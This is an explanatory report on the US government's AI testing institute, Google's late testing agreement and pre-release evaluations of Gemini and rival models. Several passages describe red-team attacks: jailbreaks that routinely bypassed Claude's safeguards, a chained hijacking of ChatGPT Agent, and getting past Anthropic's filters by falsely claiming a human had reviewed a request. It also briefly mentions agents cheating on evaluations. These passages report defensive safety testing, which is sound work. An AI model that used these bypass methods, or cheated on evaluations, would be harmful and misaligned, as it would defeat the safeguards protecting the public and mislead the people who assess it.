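# Google and the US government's AI testing institute (AISI, later CAISI): agreements and the testing of Gemini models

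## The US testing institute and what a testing agreement involves

The United States government runs a small institute that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, mainly whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and has had three names since NIST set it up in 2024. Developers voluntarily sign agreements and give the institute access to their models, which its staff test, in some cases before public release.

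Google signed a testing agreement later than its two main rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, signed in August 2024, when NIST announced no agreement with Google. Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that develops the Gemini models, signed in May 2026. On 30 September 2026, Google announced a new top model in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Google said it was working with the US government to give officials access before the wide release, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*. The wide release came on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

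It is harder to tell how much the institute has learned about Argon or any other Gemini model, because the text of the agreement is not public and neither side has said much about the testing.

### NIST and its institute

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works with NIST on AI, describes NIST's job as promoting American innovation and competitiveness by advancing measurement science, standards and technology. An executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 brought AI safety into the agency's work. Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that NIST formally established the institute in February 2024, and that its first tasks included developing standards for the safety and security of AI systems.

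Google belonged to a consortium of companies that supported the new institute, along with Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. So in August 2024 Google already had a formal tie to the institute, but no announced agreement to hand over models for testing.

The institute's names, in order:

- US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), from February 2024 to June 2025.
- Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from June 2025 to autumn 2026.
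- Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), since autumn 2026.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first change on 3 June 2025, judging by a notice from Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He kept the institute inside NIST and, as NIST (2025) told its staff and partners, made it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. The latest name follows the vocabulary of President Trump, who began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

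The institute has not had the power to stop a company from releasing a model under any of these names. Its duties, which NIST sets out on the web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations, helping industry write voluntary standards and assessing foreign systems. The page does not list licensing, approval or recall among them. The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of intended cooperation without legal force. In May 2025, a week before he renamed the institute, Lutnick said that people wanted somewhere to go to ask whether a model was safe, and added, "we're not going to regulate it," in remarks that ETCentric reproduced in *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

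*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) contrasts AI testing with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. The AI institute can run roughly comparable tests if a developer gives it access to a model, but it has no binding standard to judge the results against, and the company can release the model regardless of the results.

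The institute is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the Associated Press reported in November 2026. That would put the budget of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in 2023, at roughly $80 million. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, yet it spends far less on this work than Britain, which relies on other countries' technology, according to its own minister. UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American institute counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, but the two totals are not directly comparable because a single model can go through several evaluations.

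### The main dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden issues an executive order on AI safety |
| February 2024 | NIST formally establishes the US AI Safety Institute |
| 29 August 2024 | NIST announces agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic; Google does not sign |
| 3 June 2025 | Lutnick announces that the institute will become CAISI |
| 5 May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign agreements with CAISI |
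| June 2026 | A new executive order lets the government designate "covered frontier models", those with advanced cyber capabilities |
| 30 September 2026 | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon and says it is working on government access |
| 13 October 2026 | Google releases Argon widely |
| By 8 November 2026 | The institute has become CAISSI, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research |

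### How a pre-deployment evaluation runs

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model by outsiders before its developer releases it. The agreements are unpublished, so this account of the steps relies on descriptions from NIST, the developers and outside monitors.

The 2024 memoranda gave the institute access to models both before and after public release. The 2026 agreements, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also cover testing at both stages, along with joint research. Developers frequently supply a version of the model with some or all of its safeguards removed, because an ordinary commercial model will usually refuse to help with a weapon, and the tester then can't measure its underlying ability. The normal version is still worth testing to find out how much effort it takes to get past the protections, since a dangerous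 ability behind strong protections poses a different problem from one behind protections that fail within hours.

The tests concentrate on the institute's stated priorities of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the same three areas, plus safeguards, as the scope of CAISI's work for one developer. It also lists private testers, whose methods illustrate this kind of work. SecureBio combined fixed sets of questions, multi-step tasks, and attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous biological information. Pattern Labs simulated attacks on networks and checked whether the model could discover and exploit software flaws.

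For that developer, the longest continuous access any outside tester got before a release was between two and three weeks. Testers who need new tasks for a new model have to build them in that time or without access to the model.

Specialists from other parts of the government can take part in the institute's evaluations, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts on AI that the institute convenes from several agencies. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, although the institute's own remit is to lead the unclassified evaluations. Government testers probably have the most to add to private testing in classified work because, unlike contractors without clearance, officials with access to intelligence on real weapons programmes can judge whether a model's answer would help one. But Logan Koepke of the civil rights group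 Upturn told the Associated Press that if companies hire their own outside evaluators, the purpose of government testing becomes unclear.

Testing methods themselves have weaknesses. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision), told the Associated Press that there is not yet a standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Earlier methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight and miss a serious mistake along the way. The institute's research blog has a post on cheating in agent evaluations. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, and poor test design may also explain a bad score.

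After testing, the institute shares its findings with the developer, which decides what to do about them. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements". OpenAI says it worked with the American and British institutes on safeguards against biological misuse and on end-to-end tests of its products for security problems, and that this work led to real improvements in security. This is the company's account of its own products, but it at least shows the kind of change an evaluation can prompt.

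Publication, if it happens, is the last step. The institute can issue an assessment, the developer can mention the test in its model card (the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests), or both can say nothing publicly. Officials may learn a great deal from an evaluation that is never made public.

### Google's own tests

Google also tests its models under its own policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, which it first published in May 2024 and revised in February and September 2025 (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). The framework covers four areas of severe risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; the automation of machine learning research; and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

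In each area, Google sets Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without added protections. Google's safety report on Argon, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes one of them, Cyber Uplift Level 1, at which a model could significantly help attackers who pursue high-impact cyberattacks.

The framework and the institute's testing both cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. The framework also covers harmful manipulation and automated research, which the institute does not name among the risks it focuses on, so even a thorough government evaluation might leave Google to assess them.

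The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has headings for "Independent External Safety Testing" under several kinds of risk, but external testers are not necessarily government bodies. Of the testers that the Future of Life Institute listed for one developer, only CAISI and UK AISI were governmental. The rest were private companies and non-profits.

### Four questions with separate answers

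It is tempting to read "Google has an agreement with the institute" as "the government has tested Gemini". Between those two statements lie several steps, any of which can fail. For a given Gemini model there are four things to find out:

1. Was there an agreement between Google and the institute at the time?
2. Did Google give the institute access to that model, and did it do so before release?
3. Did the institute test it?
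4. Did the institute or Google publish the results?

A testing agreement does not guarantee access to a developer's later models, as Britain's experience with Anthropic shows. UK AISI also relies on voluntary agreements with the major developers, and in 2024 it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In a letter published in September 2026, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its newer model, Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. According to press reports that month, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete.

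Testing does not always lead to publication either. When NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, it said that some involved advanced models that were still unreleased, and it named none of them. A published assessment also does not prove that an agreement exists. The institute has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with which it has announced no agreement. Testers could obtain the model without the company's help because Z.ai had released its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) on 16 June 2026.

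Company statements often leave unclear whether the institute tested a model. Digital Trends' account of Google's statement about Argon refers to US government agencies in general, which may or may not include the institute. In April 2025 Fortune (2025) asked Google whether the American or British institute had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro. A spokesperson's statement did not address the question, although Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. It is therefore unclear whether either institute had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro or tested it.

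## August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign, Google does not

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced its first testing agreements with AI developers, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. Google did not sign one, although it already belonged to the institute's consortium and had promised three times since July 2023 to allow some form of outside testing of its models.

### The terms

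The public knows the terms mainly from NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to its "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to evaluate models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

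The British role followed from a separate agreement between the two institutes to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that UK AISI had already used this partnership to share its test results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. American officials therefore had test results on an Anthropic model about two months before they announced an agreement with the company.

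NIST did not say what counts as a major new model, how long before release the institute would receive one, or whether it would publish the results. The memoranda have no legal force, so a company could withhold a model without breaking the law. The companies still committed to more than they had in their earlier promises to the Biden administration. FedScoop wrote that the agreements "go deeper" because they let the government review models and work on them with the companies.

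Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, said the institute would "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on X earlier that month that he supported "pre-release testing" by the institute, as Tech Policy Press noted.

### What the institute tested in 2024

The institute published evaluations of one model from each company that year, both conducted jointly with UK AISI. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, and NIST published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and NIST published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December. The testers gave each company their findings before it released its model.

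NIST said the testers had access to both models for "a limited period" but did not say how many days. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet less than eight weeks after NIST announced the agreement, so the testers probably had access to it for less time than that.

In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe running trial versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and reading the results by hand to find faults that might have held the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and test environments before running the full set. The o1 test needed an extra round because the early version that OpenAI supplied had trouble calling software tools and formatting its answers. Staff changed the prompts, added simple mechanisms to help the model recover from errors, found that some problems remained, and ran everything again (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

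Both evaluations covered cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. The two institutes ran separate tests and compared each new model with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows the main scores next to the best score from any comparison model.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
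| UK AISI: "apprentice"-level hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% (46% in the technical report) | 46% |
| US AISI: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Small gaps in these scores mean little, because in a set of 40 hacking challenges the difference between 32.5% and 35% is one challenge. The 18 that o1 solved are a clearer gain, and they included three cryptography challenges that no comparison model solved. US AISI counted a challenge as solved if o1 succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, since someone using a model for hacking can often check whether an attempt worked and try again. When the testers averaged over single attempts instead, o1's success rate fell to 35%, against 30% for the best comparison model.

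Some of the published figures conflict. NIST's summary put o1 ten points behind the best comparison model on UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, but the institutes' technical report gives both 46%. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% on the machine-learning test in the report a month earlier, but when it was among the comparison models for o1, the best of them reached 49%. Comparing figures across the table is therefore an unreliable way to rank o1 against Sonnet.

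In biology, US AISI used questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without added software, Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts in every category tested except reading tables from research papers. With bioinformatics tools, it beat both the comparison models and the human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Tools also improved o1's results, so testing the models alone would have understated what a user with ordinary laboratory software could do with them. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model.

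The testers also tried to break Sonnet's safeguards. US AISI used publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and in most cases they worked. UK AISI also used its own jailbreaks and found that it could routinely bypass the protections it tested. The published evaluation of o1 did not include safeguard tests, and the version of o1 that the testers received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release.

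When US AISI tested o1, staff from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The cyber specialists read transcripts of the models' attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the models might be able to do in real attacks.

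The institutes warned in both technical reports against reading the results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had measured a few abilities over a short time, and had spent far less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it, so they may have underestimated the models. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its system card for o1, the safety document it published with the model, but left out the results.

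The institutes did not include a Gemini model in either evaluation, even for comparison.

### Google's promises to allow outside testing

Google's first relevant promise was among the voluntary commitments from seven companies that the White House announced on 21 July 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), committed each company to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that included "national security concerns, such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

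The word "external" did not commit Google to government testing, because the companies could choose the "independent domain experts" they promised to draw on. They also promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", but this did not cover access to models. Fortune pointed out at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

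The promises about particular models also covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's own PaLM 2. A new Google model that only matched its rivals would arguably not have been covered.

In November 2023, Google came closer to promising government testing at the AI safety summit in Bletchley Park, England. Google and Google DeepMind were among the companies that agreed to arrangements for government agencies in ten countries, including the United States and Britain, to test next-generation models before and after deployment, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. In a summit statement published by the UK government, governments recognised their growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries.

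The arrangement depended on companies handing over their models, which they were slow to do. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given the British institute the pre-release access they had agreed to provide, according to Computer Weekly. By June 2024, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had provided it, according to Tech Policy Press. Google therefore had a working relationship with the British government's tester before the American agreements existed.

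The third set of promises came at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Google was one of 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits the signatories to "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. The wording on evaluations is weaker. Companies "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", and the text gives home governments and independent third parties as examples of who might carry them out.

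The Seoul commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, even though Google DeepMind is based in London. The commitments thus suggested the US government as a possible tester of Google's models but did not require Google to use it. Signatories also agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, and a company could have kept that promise by explaining that no government took part.

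An agreement with the institute gives one named tester a way to access a company's new models. Google's earlier promises, by contrast, would have let it use private evaluators for the same purpose, and it did use some. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts that help test its models, including Gemini 3.

### Membership of the consortium

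Google's other formal link to the institute was its membership of the institute's consortium. NIST (2024) published the first list of members in February 2024. It included Google and more than 200 other organisations, such as Bank of America, the New York Public Library, Kaiser Permanente and the National Retail Federation. Most members have no advanced AI model to test, so joining could not have meant agreeing to supply one.

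Members could still offer models if they wanted to. When NIST renamed the consortium in 2026, MeriTalk reported that participation was open to organisations able to contribute expertise, products, data or models. Google could meet that condition by sending staff to discuss guidelines. It was still a member at that point, and its *How we're partnering with the industry, governments and civil society* lists the consortium among its work with governments, next to the White House commitments.

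### The other companies without an agreement

Several other large developers were in Google's position in August 2024. The table shows which of the main American companies had joined each initiative.

| Company | White House commitments, July 2023 | Consortium, February 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Testing agreement, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
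| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | No |

Of the companies in the table that had signed the Seoul commitments, only OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements. Google was one of the five that did not. Google, Microsoft and xAI did not get agreements until May 2026, and Meta was not part of that round.

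The institute could test some models without an agreement with the company that made them. NIST reported that in October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which they could run themselves because Meta had published its weights. They used standard public tests of arithmetic, reading comprehension and performance in fourteen languages. Their aim was to learn how to run tests together, not to discover anything new about the model.

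Google does not publish the weights of its main Gemini models. The institute could have tested a released Gemini model through Google's ordinary commercial service, but it would have needed Google's help to test one before release or to get a version with reduced safeguards.

### Why Google did not sign

Neither Google nor the institute appears to have explained publicly, in 2024 or 2025, why they had no agreement, or to have confirmed that they were negotiating. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, said in August 2024 that the first agreements were "just the start", which suggests that she expected more companies to sign but does not show which ones she was talking to. Google's reply to Fortune about Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025 did not explain the lack of an agreement either. Any explanation is therefore an inference, though some fit the known facts better than others.

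The best-supported explanation is that Google was already working with UK AISI and saw less need for an American agreement. Google had given UK AISI access to models by June 2024, and the British and American institutes had agreed to share access and research. UK AISI could therefore have shared results on Gemini with the American institute, as it did with its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Anthropic had also worked with UK AISI and still signed with the American institute, which counts against this explanation. There is also no public evidence that UK AISI passed on any results about Gemini.

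Google and the institute may also have been in talks that were unfinished in August 2024. Kelly's remark is compatible with this, and the companies that signed in 2026 did so together, which might mean that a wider round of negotiations had been going on for some time. Google's agreement came 20 months after the first ones, but in that period a new administration took office and changed the institute's name and mission, so a negotiation that began in 2024 could have stalled for reasons unrelated to Google. NIST's announcement called the 2026 agreements "new" and did not mention earlier talks.

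Google's absence may have been the institute's choice. The institute was less than a year old in August 2024 and had a small budget, so it may have chosen to begin with two companies. It said in both of its 2024 reports that limited time and resources had restricted the tests. However, no official is known to have said that the institute turned a developer away. An agreement also does not oblige the institute to test every model at once, so signing one with Google would have taken few resources.

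OpenAI and Anthropic may also have had stronger reasons to sign than Google did. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) set the agreements in the context of a growing push to regulate the most dangerous risks of AI, including a disputed bill in California. A company that wanted to show it could manage those risks without new laws, or that favoured federal testing, had good reason to sign that summer. Altman's public support for testing by the institute is consistent with this. But Google faced the same political pressure, so the argument better explains why OpenAI and Anthropic signed than why Google did not.

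Finally, Google may have preferred commitments that let it choose its own testers. The White House and Seoul commitments both allowed this, and Google continued to use private evaluators. But OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted the same commitments and still signed with the institute, so the wording of the commitments cannot explain why Google did not. Explaining Google's decision would require evidence of what its managers thought about government testing in 2024, and none is public.

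## June 2025: the AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On 3 June 2025, nine months after OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute would still make voluntary agreements and test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but Lutnick removed the word "safety" from its name and duties and assigned it to assess foreign AI systems. Google had asked the new administration for much the same kind of testing three months earlier, but did not sign an agreement until May 2026.

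### The change of administration

President Trump took office in January 2025 and signed an executive order that month on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The institute had grown out of his predecessor's AI policy. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, it changed significantly at the start of the new term and looked set to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI. Congress had never set the institute's duties in law, so Lutnick could redefine them with an announcement.

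Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). His complaint is hard to reconcile with the institute's record, since the institute had no power to regulate and its agreements were voluntary.

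### What Lutnick kept, dropped and added

The institute was already industry's "primary point of contact" in the government when Lutnick presented that role as part of the change. President Biden had assigned it in a national security memorandum in October 2024. The memorandum directed the Commerce Department to work through the institute to set up voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A White House fact sheet called the institute industry's "primary port of contact" and described closer ties with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies, and Lutnick kept those ties.

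The main thing Lutnick dropped was the language of safety. His statement uses the word only in the institute's old name. In August 2024 the institute had planned to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic, and NIST had said the evaluations would cover "a range of risk areas". The new duties refer to security instead, and CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

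Lutnick did not define "demonstrable". The word seems meant to exclude dangers that nobody can yet show in a test, such as an AI system escaping human control. His list omits software and AI development, which the 2024 evaluations had also covered, although "such as" leaves room for it. He also did not say whether testing would happen before or after a model's release, but CAISI continued to get early access to some systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic later described.

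The clearest addition to the institute's work was foreign AI. Lutnick told CAISI to assess the capabilities of adversaries' systems, how widely people were adopting foreign systems, and the state of international competition. He also told it to look for attempts at foreign influence and for security flaws in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways for an attacker to get in or change how a system behaves). CAISI later published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Axios noted.

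In 2024 the institute had tested models jointly with Britain and Singapore. It was now also expected to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had lobbied for the institute, called the new body a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) argued that the focus had shifted from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported a greater focus on the commercial potential of AI alongside continued work on safety and vulnerabilities.

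The first description is more accurate for a developer deciding whether to hand over a model, because the institute still offered a voluntary agreement with the same agency and tests in mostly the same areas. Carvao's argument is stronger on the institute's public purpose, since Lutnick treated foreign regulation as a threat and American dominance as a goal when he set the institute's duties.

### The AI Action Plan

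On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, its strategy for AI, which gave CAISI a much longer list of work. The main tasks, most of them summarised in the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), were:

- **Frontier models:** lead the evaluation of national security risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and new kinds of security flaws. CAISI was to do this in partnership with the developers, Cybersecurity Dive reported.
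- **Chinese models:** study whether they repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship, and publish the results where appropriate, according to Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*.
- **Foreign projects:** help other agencies gather intelligence on advanced AI work abroad that affects national security.
- **Research:** work with the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on understanding how AI systems work inside, keeping them under human control and making them resist attacks.
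- **Defence and emergencies:** help protect critical infrastructure, prepare the government to respond to AI incidents and write security standards for data centres that handle sensitive government work.

The research task makes CAISI's mission broader than Lutnick's three examples of demonstrable risks. Keeping AI systems under human control is one of the main concerns of AI safety researchers, and the plan included it seven weeks after Lutnick removed the word "safety" from the institute's duties.

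Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on evaluating frontier models but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The plan made recommendations and did not give CAISI any power to require developers to hand over models. CAISI also had little money for its many tasks.

The law firm Steptoe thought CAISI's evaluations could prompt other agencies to issue regulations, particularly if the evaluations revealed risks that existing rules could address. Companies therefore had some reason to be cautious about signing an agreement, even though the testing was voluntary.

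### The renegotiated agreements

When NIST announced the agreement with Google DeepMind on 5 May 2026, it also disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). According to MeriTalk, the changes were meant to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

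NIST did not publish the new texts or say when the companies accepted them. Since the terms reflect the Action Plan, the parties presumably settled them after 23 July 2025, at some point in a period of more than nine months. The changes probably moved the agreements towards security and away from general safety research, in line with Lutnick's directives, but outsiders cannot compare the old and new wording.

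Both companies published accounts of their work with the institute on 12 September 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it had recently expanded the partnership to cover the security of its products. This may mean new terms or only a new project under the old ones.

The project concerned ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites and software for a user. CAISI received early access and later attacked the released version. Its staff found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent. This attack worked about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged into. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

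Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government testing of the filters meant to stop people from getting dangerous information out of its models. Anthropic gave the testers several early versions of the filters, models with different levels of protection (including none) and direct access to the filters' scores. The testers got past the filters by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed a request. They also built a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, and Anthropic redesigned part of its protections in response.

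Anthropic did not separate CAISI's findings from those of the British institute, so it is hard to tell how much CAISI contributed. Both accounts come from companies with an interest in showing that voluntary testing works, but they describe specific flaws and fixes, which is better evidence of useful testing than a general statement of support. Some of the work took place around or after the renaming, so the change of name did not end the cooperation.

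Anthropic wrote that it was "heartened" that other developers, which it did not name, were working with the two institutes, and it encouraged more to do so. Two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) named only those two companies. It described CAISI's task under the Action Plan as working with leading American developers to "actively protect the private sector from AI security risks". By then, officials were presenting the institute partly as a service to the companies it tested.

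### Google's public position

Google had supported the institute before Trump took office. In October 2024 it was one of more than 60 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, that signed a letter organised by ITI, a technology trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ITI and ARI, 2024). The signatories asked congressional leaders to authorise the institute by law and fund it, and described its work as including "pre-deployment testing and evaluation". Committees in both houses had already approved bills for this purpose, but Congress did not enact them.

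Two months after OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing, Google was publicly backing a permanent institute that would test models before release but had not agreed to supply its own models for testing.

Google's fullest statement in 2025 came on 13 March, when the administration was collecting ideas for the Action Plan. In Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), the company called it "particularly valuable" for the government to be able to evaluate frontier models in areas where it has special expertise. Its examples were national security, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It suggested that the Commerce Department and NIST could lead on:

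1. creating voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks;
2. writing guidelines for security and for scaling up models responsibly;
3. researching safety benchmarks and protections;
4. helping a private industry of AI evaluators to develop.

Google did not name the AI Safety Institute, although that part of NIST already did much of this work. OpenAI did name it that spring, proposing voluntary cooperation between companies and the government, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute", according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. Google may have avoided the name because the institute's future was uncertain, or because the company cared more about the work than about which office did it. The omission is weak evidence that Google opposed the institute, given the letter it had signed five months earlier.

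Google also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose other members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. In its own March 2025 response, the Forum (2025) asked the United States to keep supporting and investing in the science of AI security and safety.

In its response, Google proposed what it called "home government" testing. A developer whose AI had capabilities critical to national security would work with its own country's government on "narrowly targeted, scientifically rigorous assessments". Under this approach, which Google summed up as "test once, run everywhere", other countries would accept the results so that the developer would not have to repeat the tests in each market.

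This gave Google a commercial reason to want American testing, since a US test could spare it further tests in Europe or Asia. But the proposal did not fit well with Google's practice at the time, since the British government was the one publicly known to have received early access to its models.

But Google also argued in the same document that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models, and opposed rules that would force companies to disclose trade secrets. It wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier AI. Google's blog summary of the response mentioned protocols and benchmarks for the risks of frontier systems but did not mention government evaluation.

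In a report to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Google wrote that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needed their expertise to judge how close a model was to one of its Critical Capability Levels. Like its earlier promises, this left the choice of testers to Google.

### What the change meant for Google

Google faced no penalty under the new mission for not having an agreement, and CAISI still could not demand an unreleased Gemini model. But Google did not get the kind of help that OpenAI and Anthropic described that September, in which government specialists found flaws in their products and reported them privately.

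The institute's narrower, security-focused mission may have made it easier for Google to sign later. Lutnick's list of risks closely matches the areas in which Google had asked for government evaluations in March 2025, and his instruction to resist foreign regulation matches its complaints about foreign rules and duplicate testing. The change would also have reassured a company that feared the institute would become a general regulator of AI safety.

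The dates only modestly support this reading. Google signed eleven months after Lutnick's announcement and more than nine months after the Action Plan, so neither led quickly to an agreement. Testing was already voluntary and concentrated on cybersecurity and biology in 2024. Google had also backed a law for the institute when it still had "safety" in its name, so it is hard to identify an obstacle that the renaming removed.

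A simpler explanation for the delay is that CAISI had to renegotiate its existing agreements and may have wanted to settle the updated terms with OpenAI and Anthropic before offering them to others. NIST said the 2026 agreements "build on" the renegotiated partnerships, which is consistent with that order of events. If so, the new mission could have shaped Google's agreement even though the agreement came almost a year later.

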